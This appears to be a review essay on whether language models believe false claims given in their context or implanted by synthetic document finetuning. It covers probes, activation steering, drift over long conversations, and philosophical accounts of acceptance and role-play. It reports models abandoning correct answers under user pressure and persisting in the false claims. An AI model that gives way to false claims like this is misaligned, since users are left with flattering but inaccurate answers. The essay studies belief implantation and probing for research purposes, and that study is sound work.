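Adding trusted evidence while keeping the whole conversation raised accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%. But Shnaidman built this evidence from the benchmark's correct answers, so the models could have adopted it as another supplied claim. The result shows that new text can outweigh old text, but it doesn't show that the models recovered their own knowledge.

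The conversations also included the models' own replies under pressure. Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate the influence of the user's claims from a tendency to stay consistent with those replies.

### Branching from the first false answer

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied how models respond after a user talks them out of a correct answer. A model first had to answer two wordings of the same question correctly. A simulated user then contradicted it, up to four times, until it explicitly gave a particular false answer. The researchers froze the conversation at that point and asked each follow-up question in a separate branch, so that no follow-up could affect another.

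Models that give in to a user's false claims at similar rates can differ in how often they recover. Llama 3.2 3B gave in on 300 of 313 questions and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B on 62 of 67. When asked to set the user's claims aside, DeepSeek answered all 62 correctly, but Llama answered only 24 of its 300 correctly. Llama answered 267 of those 300 correctly in a fresh conversation, so it had not lost the knowledge.

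The wording of those two follow-ups differed, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter control on 46 cases in which Llama had given in. Every branch ended with the same instruction to answer from its own knowledge and disregard any prior claims. Only the preceding history changed:

| **History before the final question** | **Correct** | **Repeats the false answer** | **Neither** |
|---|---|---|---|
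| Full conversation, including the pressure | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| Original question and the model's correct answer | 32 | 1 | 13 |
| Original question and a neutral reply | 42 | 0 | 4 |
| None | 41 | 0 | 5 |

The model, the facts and the final question are the same, so the difference between 16 and 42 correct answers comes from the history. But the false claim's lasting influence does not explain all of that difference. Of the 30 failures with the full history, 17 repeated the false answer, which is clearer evidence that the claim persisted. The other 13 did not repeat it, and the model also failed without giving the false answer 13 times when the only earlier claim was its own correct answer. Perhaps it took the instruction to disregard prior claims as a reason to doubt that answer.

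The sample is small, comes from one small model, and includes only questions on which the model had already given in. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 44 to 70 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but its size is uncertain. In an earlier run of the full-history condition, with slightly different technical settings, the model got only 7 of the 46 questions right.

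Other models mostly recovered with the conversation still in place. Qwen 3.5 4B answered 27 of 31 questions correctly with the full history and 30 with a neutral one. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 30 of 34 correctly with the full history and 33 with a neutral one. Six larger models gave in 87 times in total, then answered 79 of those questions correctly with the history and 75 in a fresh conversation. For these models, giving in looks more like going along with the user than a lasting change of view.

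The evidence on the model's own replies is mixed. In the earlier run, Llama got 9 of 46 right when the researchers replaced the user's last challenge with neutral text but left Llama's own false answer in place, and 20 when they deleted both. This suggests that its own answer made it less accurate. But in a test on 167 conversations from Llama and Qwen, it made little difference whether the model's earlier reply asserted the false answer or only quoted it as unverified.

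A model that answers correctly after a correction may just have adopted the new claim. In another test, models that had given in to a false claim accepted an unsupported correction to the right answer in 108 of 115 cases. When the new claim was false but came with verified evidence for the truth, they answered correctly in only 24. They seem to have followed the latest claim more than the evidence.

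### Drift over a long conversation

A model's answers can also shift when nobody gives it a specific false claim. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models a question, gave them a long task, then asked the question again. In some tasks, two models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, or researched them online.

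The researchers recorded which of two positions the model chose and, separately, what it did in a task where each action implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. The answers changed in these percentages of cases:

| **Model** | **Stated view, after debate** | **Action, after debate** | **Stated view, after reading** | **Action, after reading** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
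| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

Persuasion with relevant facts changed GPT-5's stated view in 72.7% of cases. Under persuasion, stated views changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Online research usually changed stated views less than reading did, perhaps because the research tool kept only short excerpts and summaries.

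A change in both words and actions is better evidence of belief than a change in words alone. But these totals don't show whether the same questions changed in both measures, and after debate, Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views. The questions also concerned values and politics, where a good argument can justify changing one's mind. Finally, comparing answers before and after a task doesn't show how many would have changed after an irrelevant text of the same length.

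Geng and colleagues tested what caused the shift after reading by hiding up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. When Grok 4 read conservative texts and answered a selected set of questions, its answers changed in 90% of cases with the full text and in 83% to 90% with sentences hidden. So the model probably wasn't just adopting specific statements. It may have absorbed the text's general outlook or begun to imitate its voice, which would be closer to playing a part.

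The researchers asked their questions immediately after each task and did not measure how long the changes lasted. The results therefore show drift while the material is present, but they do not show whether the drift persists after someone corrects or removes the material.

### Influence without a change in the weights

Deleting the conversation worked in all 14 of Shnaidman's combinations, which is unsurprising because the models' weights had not changed. A claim taught through synthetic document finetuning would have remained.

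A false claim can still affect later conversations without any training. Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. If a note contains the false claim, the model receives it again, even though the user sees a new chat.

Starting a new conversation also removes useful information. Dutta and colleagues tested a procedure for cases where the model changed its answer. The procedure asked the model again in two new conversations and kept the result only if both answers agreed. This eliminated the false answers that had persisted, 2 out of 200. But when the user's correction had been right, correct answers fell from 163 out of 200 to none.

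## Measurements inside the model

A model may repeat a false claim in the conversation because it trusts the claim, is following instructions or is playing a role, and researchers can rarely tell which from its answers alone. They have therefore also looked inside models. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations or the model's internal state. If these numbers differ between claims the model takes to be true and claims it only repeats, researchers could detect the difference without relying on the model's answers.

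### How a truth probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher gives the model a set of true and false statements and records its internal state at the end of each. The researcher then looks for weights that separate the two groups:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Most of the studies below use logistic regression, which converts a score s into a probability of truth, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of 2 means about 88%. Fitting the regression sets the weights so that true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a statement's activations lie along that direction.

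Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 statements about categories, for example that a text about a Colombian airline describes a company (true) or an artist (false). They checked that the probe also worked on other collections of simple statements, then applied it to claims such as the false baking temperature.

Using a probe this way assumes that the model encodes truth in the same direction for airlines and for cakes. It also assumes that the training statements differ only in truth, which is hard to arrange because true statements are usually also the ones people write more often and the ones a good assistant would give as answers. A supplied claim separates these properties, because 450 °F is false but may be the expected answer given the document. The probe's output for the claim therefore depends on which of these properties it detects.

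### False answers from models that could do better

Early results suggested that a probe could find the correct answer even when the model gave a false one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) placed a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question. Most models were little affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. A probe on UnifiedQA's activations scored 82.1% without the misleading examples and 83.8% with them. The researchers found this probe using contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives consistent readings on yes-or-no questions and doesn't require the right answers.

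Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats the experiment, the probe learned only from prompts without the name and then had to find the correct answers in prompts with it. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

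So a model can give a wrong answer while its activations still indicate the right one, much as a witness can say "screwdriver" and remember the hammer. But neither experiment gave the model any reason to think its wrong answer was true. The name "Bob" has no bearing on the question, and the misleading examples were about other questions. A document about cakes, however, does provide evidence about what the user is asking.

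*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) used three probing methods on four models to measure how the probability assigned to a statement changed after a text that supported or contradicted it. The probabilities responded to this evidence, so they reflected more than what the models had learned in training. However, they also shifted considerably after texts that had no bearing on the statement. A small rise in a claim's probability after a passage may therefore have nothing to do with the passage's argument.

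The researchers also altered the activations directly, and when they moved a premise along the probe's direction, related statements moved too. If the same holds for baking, moving "all cakes bake at 450 °F" toward true would also move "this sponge cake bakes at 450 °F" toward true. This suggests that the models partly use the direction to draw inferences, which a correlation between the probe and the truth could not show.

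### A switch between the passage and memory

Other researchers have looked for where in a model the source of an answer is determined. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) reports that activations in the middle layers indicate whether an answer comes from the context or from training. The most informative activations are at the words that name a relation, such as "capital of".

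In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found a way to control whether a model answers from its context or from what it already knows. They gave a model a false context such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and told it either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered "France" under the first instruction and "England" under the second. After training on this task, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 got 85% to 95% of questions right.

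To find where Llama 3.1 8B chooses which source to use, they ran the same question under both instructions and copied parts of the internal processing from one run into the other. Copying the attention output in layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the answer. But the passage's answer became likely in the model's internal state only after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to determine which source the model uses, and the later ones seem to retrieve the answer.

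Minder's group then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carries the choice. If h is the internal state and u is a direction of length 1, they replaced the part of h that lies along u with a fixed amount c:

new h = h − (u · h)u + cu

Setting c to 6 made the model answer from the passage, and setting it to −6 made it answer from training. With c set this way and no instruction in the prompt, the trained model answered 83% of questions correctly both ways, compared with 95% when it received the instruction in words. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no training or examples for the task. It therefore seems that the model could already choose between sources, and that the extra training only taught it to respond reliably to the instruction.

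Minder and colleagues compare this with earlier work on individual attention heads, the small units a model uses to draw on earlier words. Yu et al. and Ortu et al. found some heads that promote the passage's answer and others that promote the answer learned in training, but intervening on them gave only limited control over the model's choice in either direction. Jin et al. controlled the choice more effectively by switching off a selected set of heads.

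These results show that a model can repeat a passage while the answer it learned in training remains available, and that a small internal change can bring that answer back. They don't show why a model follows a passage without being told to. Minder's group found the direction by varying an instruction, but a convincing passage might push the model in the same direction. The direction doesn't measure truth either, since setting it to −6 would also make the model reject a passage that corrects its mistake.

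The switch worked best when the model could copy its answer from the context. It worked less well on arithmetic in which the context changed only one step, for example by stating that 5 + 1 = 8. It may therefore have less influence on indirect tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, where the model's use of a claim is better evidence that it believes the claim.

### Truth readings that flip during a conversation

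Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a truth probe's output over whole conversations. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes-or-no questions, half of which had "yes" as the factual answer. Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (the felt qualities of conscious experience).

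The researchers added each question to the conversation twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the model's activations at that word. This let them compare activations for the factual and non-factual answers even when the model would have given only one. They trained the probe on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing.

They summarised the readings in a margin score:

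margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

For each question q, a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the other answer, and φ is the probe's score. Suppose that on the question about sound, "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, which adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3. A negative total means that the false answers score as more factual overall than the true ones. Because the margin is a difference, it doesn't change when both answers' scores rise or fall by the same amount. This matters because all the scores drifted somewhat towards "non-factual" in one of the conversations.

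Such a probe can easily mislead, as a simple game first showed. The prompt set up a game of "opposite day" with two examples of inverted answers, including one that placed all Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The margin turned negative. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the model should give, which in ordinary conversations is also the true one.

For their main experiments, the researchers therefore trained the probe on generic questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would fail on the opposite-day half, so the new probe had to identify the factual answer in both kinds of prompt.

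They then replayed two existing conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. These are the shares of questions it answered correctly:

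| **Questions** | **No earlier text** | **Opposite day** | **Consciousness conversation** | **Chakra conversation** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's own identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

It is debatable which answers to the consciousness questions are correct. The researchers count a denial of qualia as factual, and they included the chakra conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

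The flip also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker effect, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Qwen3 14B flipped on opposite day too, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation, so the researchers could not test it further.

Lampinen's group also tried contrast-consistent search, which had been robust to misleading examples in 2022. After a long conversation, the directions it found often did worse than chance, even on generic facts.

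### Playing a part or changing a belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the readings changed because the model was playing a part, not because its knowledge or beliefs had changed. Their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. Gemma's readings flipped back and forth as it processed each side in turn. An actor reading both parts would switch views like this, but people who are persuaded of something don't usually reverse their view each time the other person speaks.

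A late correction had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers extended the chakra conversation with a message in which they told the model it was being evaluated and asked it to review its replies, then added a reply that criticised them. The readings moved back towards the facts but did not fully recover. Surprisingly, the margin for generic facts also shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

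The researchers also point out that replayed scripts had about as much effect as a conversation that Gemma helped to write. This fits role-play, but it doesn't count against belief, because a model could accept a claim from a conversation no matter who wrote it.

Stories had much less effect. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings on related questions hardly moved, and a story about a language model that becomes conscious moved them only slightly more. So processing false statements isn't enough to shift the readings. But this result can't tell us whether the model is role-playing or believes its context either, since a story marked as fiction gives a reader no reason to believe its events. A factual-looking article containing the same false claims would have been a more useful comparison for the cake document.

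The way truth directions arise might also explain the flip. Lampinen's group cite experiments by Ravfogel et al. on small artificial examples, where such a direction emerged because true and false statements each tend to appear near others of the same kind. If Gemma learned its direction this way, a long run of false claims about chakras could make further false claims on that topic fit the context better. The reading would then reflect the kind of text the model is continuing.

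The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested only a few conversations and concepts. They recorded the activations after the answer had appeared, so they could not check whether the activations caused the model to choose it. Asking a question may itself have changed the role the model was playing. They also did not find the mechanism behind the flip.

In a separate experiment, researchers altered the activations just before the answer, along a direction that normally makes Gemma more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same change made Gemma more likely to say "no", but after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely. The effect a direction has in a short test can therefore reverse later in a conversation.

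### Claims from a prompt and claims from training

Slocum's group used probes to compare false claims given in a system prompt with false claims taught through synthetic document finetuning (SDF). They took multiple-choice questions, each with one answer from the false story and one true answer, and measured how often the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. In Llama 3.3 70B, this happened at high rates under both methods for all but the most egregious claims.

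This is surprising for the prompted claims, because the same models often dropped those claims when challenged. The probe's readings also moved back towards the truth when the researchers added the instruction saying that the model had learned something false, and they moved further for prompted claims than for trained ones. A probe that detected the answer called for by the conversation would show this pattern. That explanation is more plausible because the final token in these multiple-choice questions was just the letter of an answer, such as "B".

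The same probe gave less clear results on ordinary chat replies. It also classified many false replies as true in the original model, which had never received the false claims, so it probably did not carry over well to this format.

Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims and added 20 ordinary topics. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. Unlike the standard probe, this one was trained on implanted falsehoods, so it could use any regular difference between them and the truth.

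This probe identified most of the false claims, including prompted ones. It failed only on the most plausible claims from SDF, namely all of those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier news. Linear probes of this kind could not distinguish the model's representations of those claims from its representations of genuine knowledge.

But even if a probe can tell a false claim from a true one, the model may not disbelieve the false claim. The researchers examined a related probe with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. Some features concerned false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected, but others concerned "what if" scenarios, or things being normal rather than surprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may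 have detected their style.

The probe's training data included true implanted claims, which were meant to stop the probe from simply detecting synthetic documents. Without them, the probe caught more of the false claims about earlier news, which shows that synthetic document finetuning (SDF) leaves traces unrelated to truth.

### Counting words for falsehood

Sutradhar and Roger used a method that doesn't need labelled examples of truth and falsehood. A model's final step converts its internal state into a score for every word in its vocabulary. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the same conversion to the state at an earlier layer, to show which words the model would favour if it stopped there. However, earlier layers may store information in a different form from the last one.

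For each layer, the Jacobian lens fits a matrix, J, that estimates how a small change in that layer's state would change the final state. It then multiplies the layer's state, h, by J and converts the result into word scores in the usual way. This can reveal words that the model never writes. For example, a model that repeats "light travels slower than sound" might have "wrong" among its top words at a middle layer.

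Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words expressed falsehood or confusion, using a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms because Qwen's internal vocabulary mixes the two languages. They averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. At the end of the tag that held the claim, before the model began its reply, the averages were:

| **Model** | **Claim in the tag** | **Falsity words among the top ten** |
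|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Trained by ordinary SDF on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained by ordinary SDF on one false claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | True | 0.010 |

The original model produced about one falsity word for every two readings of a false claim, and almost none for a true one. The model trained to accept tagged claims showed practically no difference between true and false claims, even those it had never seen in training. Lenses fitted separately to each trained model gave the same result, so the change didn't occur because training made the original lens unreadable.

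Sutradhar and Roger cautiously conclude that the trained model is not internally flagging the claim as false. This doesn't show that the model takes the claim to be true, because a model that had stopped checking the contents of the tag would also produce no words related to falsity.

There are signs that training did weaken such checks. When the researchers put simple false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the original model averaged 1.74 falsity words and the trained models 0.31 to 0.34. When the statements were inside the tag, the trained models' counts fell almost to zero. The researchers also asked whether invented things such as the "Ondari River" were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, the model trained to accept tagged claims 11.6%, and the models trained by ordinary SDF 34.3%. A general loss of scepticism may therefore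 explain some of the drop in falsity words, though the tag clearly has an additional effect.

### Why the readings differ

Taken as measurements of one thing called belief, these results would conflict. The probe for the "Bob" models found the truth behind a false answer, while Gemma's truth readings flipped along with its answers. Prompted claims looked true to the standard probe but produced falsity words in the original Qwen3-8B. The experiments differed, however, in where the false answer came from and in what the reading had learned to detect:

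| **Study** | **Source of the false answer** | **What the reading detects** | **Reading for the false answer** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Training to make errors when "Bob" appears | Right answers in prompts without "Bob" | Usually false |
| Lampinen and colleagues | A conversation in which the model has a part | Factual answers, with and without opposite day | Factual, on the topic of the conversation |
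| Slocum and colleagues, standard probe | A persuasive system prompt or SDF | Correct categories of real things | True, except for the most egregious claims |
| Slocum and colleagues, stricter probe | The same two methods | Whatever separates implanted falsehoods from truths | False, except for the most plausible SDF claims |
| Sutradhar and Roger | One sentence in a tag | Words for falsehood and confusion | False in the original model, not flagged after training |

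Mallen's group trained its models to give wrong answers on a cue, which a model can do without changing how it represents the facts. Lampinen's conversations contained many statements consistent with the false answers. The results for prompted claims can also both be right, since the two studies used very different prompts and models. Even within one model, the activations could represent "B" as the answer to give and also represent the word "false".

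### What a probe can establish

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probing faces both empirical and conceptual obstacles. Lampinen and colleagues cite them when noting that linear methods can fail to identify a model's beliefs faithfully, and treat a long conversation as another change in conditions that can cause this failure.

A probe that works on new statements shows that a simple formula can recover the label from the model's activations. But the label may be "true", "usual" or "expected here", and the model may not use this information at all. Changing the activations and observing the result, as Minder's group did, can show that the model uses it. This doesn't establish what the direction means, and Gemma's reversed response after the chakra conversation shows that the meaning can depend on the context.

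The case for belief would be stronger if the reading predicted what the model does with a claim in other tasks and under challenge. Sutradhar and Roger checked this by comparing the number of falsity words for each claim with the claim's resistance to push-back. In the model that had also gone through reinforcement learning, claims with more falsity words were less likely to survive two objections (a correlation of −0.37). The version without reinforcement learning showed no clear relation (0.03), although it kept to its claims in 47% of conversations.

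## Whether a commitment that lasts one conversation counts as belief

Suppose a model takes an oven temperature of 450 °F from a document, uses it in every baking task and defends it against objections, while a probe classifies the claim as true. In a new conversation, the same model gives the next user 350 °F. Whether it ever believed the first figure depends partly on how the model works and partly on what we count as belief.

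### Taking a premise for granted

One answer is that the model accepted the figure for the purposes of the conversation. Bratman argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. People have limited time and attention, so they settle on partial plans and fill in the details later. It can be sensible to fix an assumption so that those details fit together. For example, an organiser who expects a dry weekend may still take rain for granted when she books a tent and hires flooring. If a friend asks about the weather, she says it will probably be dry.

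Conversations work similarly. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker says that presupposing something means taking it for granted as shared background information, or at least acting as if one does. A user who pastes in a bakery's manual and asks for a baking schedule offers the manual's figure of 450 °F as shared background. A cooperative partner could plan from that figure without first deciding whether the manual is right.

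Philosophers disagree about how acceptance relates to belief. As Soter explains, Cohen counts every premise a person reasons from as accepted, whether or not they also believe it. Stalnaker's earlier work treats belief as one kind of acceptance, alongside assumption and presupposition. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* takes nearly the opposite view, that acceptance rests on belief and is a kind of belief. Soter reserves "acceptance" for cases where people reason from something other than what they believe. So "the model accepts 450 °F" rules out belief in Soter's sense, but not in Cohen's or Stalnaker's.

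Accounts that separate the two attitudes rely on several marks, each of which suggests something to look for in a model:

| **Mark** | **Belief** | **Acceptance** | **Sign of acceptance in a model** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | People can't simply choose it | People can choose it | An instruction that contains no evidence switches the claim on or off |
| Reasons | Responds to evidence | Can rest on practical or moral reasons | The claim survives contrary evidence while the task still calls for it |
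| Scope | Holds across settings | Can apply in one setting only | The model uses 450 °F for the bakery's schedule and 350 °F for the user's own cake |
| Effort | Guides reasoning by default | Takes work to maintain | The model slips back to 350 °F when the task gets complicated |

Scope is the easiest of these to test because a researcher can put both cakes in the same conversation. Control is harder to interpret because, when a model drops a claim on request, this shows that an instruction can change its answer but doesn't show that the model chose anything.

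The last mark comes from Soter, who describes acceptance as blocking a belief wherever it would normally affect one's thinking. To accept that an unreliable friend will be on time for lunch, you arrive early, make no backup plans and avoid dwelling on the times he was late. Accepting a child's word about something serious is harder for a parent, because the suspicion could surface in almost anything they do together. Distracted people sometimes fall back on what they believe, but someone who never slipped could behave exactly like a believer and differ only in the mental work involved. If the same is true of models, behaviour alone can't always distinguish acceptance from belief.

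This picture also assumes that the trained answer is the model's default, just as the default for a lawyer defending a client she thinks guilty is her own belief, which takes effort to set aside. But Jeripity Venkata's models usually followed the document by default. It is therefore premature to classify every claim a model adopts as acceptance, although a question straight after a document is a narrow test of a model's default.

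### A character who believes it

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, attribute the belief to a character the model plays. A chatbot's conversation usually begins with hidden text that describes a helpful assistant. The model continues the text with what such an assistant would plausibly say, and each user message adds to or changes the description.

Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. When asked for the current champions, it names France, which won in 2018. A person who said this would be sincere but out of date. They deny that the model literally believes it. They describe the model as playing a truthful character, who has this belief because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have had it. Similarly, the cake document turns the assistant character into one who has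 read a baking manual and would say 450 °F.

Shanahan and colleagues think that a language model keeps a range of possible characters open, which the conversation narrows, instead of choosing one in advance and sticking to it. Similarly, a chatbot may claim to be thinking of an object in a game of twenty questions without having settled on one. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot may name different objects that all fit its earlier answers.

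On this view, a model has no hidden opinion behind the role it plays, which would explain why it can defend a claim in one conversation and reject it in the next. The view also fits the finding that Gemma's truth readings flipped between the two sides of a scripted argument. Lampinen and colleagues, including Shanahan, consider that result consistent with role-play.

Regenerating a model's reply can also help explain why it said something false. A model that is making things up will give a different answer each time, while one playing a sincere but mistaken character will keep giving much the same answer. A model playing a liar may also be consistent, but varying what the listener knows can expose the lie. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

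A model would probably say "450 °F" every time with the cake document in its context and "350 °F" every time without it. Both answers therefore count as sincere under the test. Under the role-play account, both are cases of staying in character, and so is a chatbot's statement that Paris is the capital of France. So anyone who uses this account to deny that a model believes its documents must also deny that it believes what it learned in training.

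Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, and they say it is unclear how well their account applies after the further training that turns a base model into a commercial chatbot. The distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. If a model played one stable character in nearly every conversation, it would matter less whether we called the model or the character the believer. Shanahan and colleagues also concede that the distinction looks "a little moot" once a role-played action has real effects, such as sending someone's money away.

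Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that his objection to saying that models have beliefs is about how the word is used, though the 2023 paper can read as a claim about what models really are. The word most naturally applies when someone finds something out, for example by walking over to a pot to see whether it is full of water, and then acts differently. A simple chatbot can't go and look. Shanahan thinks the word needs fewer caveats as systems gain vision, web access, the ability to run code, and eventually a body. On this view, a system that can look up other recipes or read an oven thermometer is a better candidate for believing 450 °F than one that can only read the manual.

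### Conditions on what is inside the model

Some sceptics argue that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans also came to track the truth. Similarly, a model might track truth because doing so helps it predict text. They therefore look for an internal representation that marks statements as true or false, and propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling it belief-like.

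**Accuracy.** The representation should usually be right about questions on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. A probe that classifies "cakes bake at 450 °F" as true can still meet this condition if it classifies settled facts correctly while the document is in the context. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which would better suit a model given a misleading document, but they chose truth because it is much easier to test and explains more of a model's success.

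Coherence requires the representation to be roughly consistent across rewordings and logical combinations. If the model marks 450 °F as the right temperature, it should mark "cakes do not bake at 450 °F" as false, and "cakes bake at 450 °F and Paris is in France" as true. Existing probes have performed poorly on this even for ordinary facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that one method's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. Coherence is harder for a supplied claim like the one about 450 °F, because the claim also conflicts with other facts the model has learned about baking, which the document may not mention.

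**Uniformity** requires that the same way of reading the representation work across subjects, such as cities and plants. For a supplied claim, it should presumably also work across sources, so that one probe can read both the document's claims and trained facts. A model that stored 450 °F separately, as a claim made by the document, would fail this requirement. Slocum's group got different results for prompted claims from their two probes, so it remains unclear whether such claims meet it. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a partly practical requirement. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would find them hard to read.

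**Use** means that the model should rely on the representation when it decides what to write. In one of their illustrations, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers then alter its internal state so that its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. Researchers could test the cake claim the same way by moving its representation towards false, leaving the document in place, and checking whether the bakery's schedule changes. They would need several tasks because a belief's effect also depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, an honest adviser and a liar both benefit from accurate beliefs but say different things.

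None of the four conditions requires a belief to last. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require this, and note that models may update their beliefs temporarily in response to a prompt. So a claim that exists only in the context could count as a belief on their account if it met the conditions while it was there.

### A probability that changes with the context

In a different sense of the word, every model that adapts to its context updates its beliefs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the text in a prompt as evidence about which of several hypotheses, or "concepts", fits the conversation. A concept might be a personality that the answers should match. For a concept c, its alternative c′ and a context x, Bayes' rule gives:

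log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right measures how likely the concept was before the model read the context, and the second measures how strongly the context favours it. If the total is L, the probability of the concept is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), the same formula that converts a truth probe's score into a probability.

In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered whether it would say various statements, after reading up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered like, for example, a psychopath or a narcissist. Bigelow and colleagues assumed that later examples add less than earlier ones, which gives, for N examples:

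L = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting value, γ is the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly further examples lose their effect. Take the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that L = −4 + √N:

| **Examples in the context** | **L** | **Probability of the concept** |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

The probability changes slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, and the model's answers followed this pattern. Altering the activations along a suitable direction adds a constant to L. In the example, adding 1 would lower the number of prompt examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 9. The fitted formula also predicted the model's behaviour at alteration strengths that weren't used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that examples in a prompt and changes to the activations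 combine in a regular way, at least on average and for choices between two concepts.

"Belief" has a weaker meaning here than in the other accounts. To fit the formula, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of the concept equals the probability of an answer that matches it, so by this definition the model can't believe one thing and say another. A model convinced by the cake document, one following an instruction to use it and one playing a baker would all receive the same score if they said "450 °F" equally often. The hypothesis can also be about the conversation instead of the world. A model may become nearly certain that answers here should come from the manual without having any view on how cakes bake. A high score for the psychopathic personality means that the model answers as a psychopath would, not that it considers itself one.

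This account fits well with role-play. Shanahan and colleagues describe a range of characters that narrows as the conversation goes on, and Bigelow and colleagues estimate how much weight one of those characters has.

### Where the accounts disagree

| **Account** | **Must a belief outlast the conversation?** | **Must it hold across roles?** | **Who or what believes?** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance in a context | No fixed duration, but it shouldn't depend on one purpose | Yes | The person who reasons from the premise |
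| Role-play | No | No, since each character has its own beliefs | The character |
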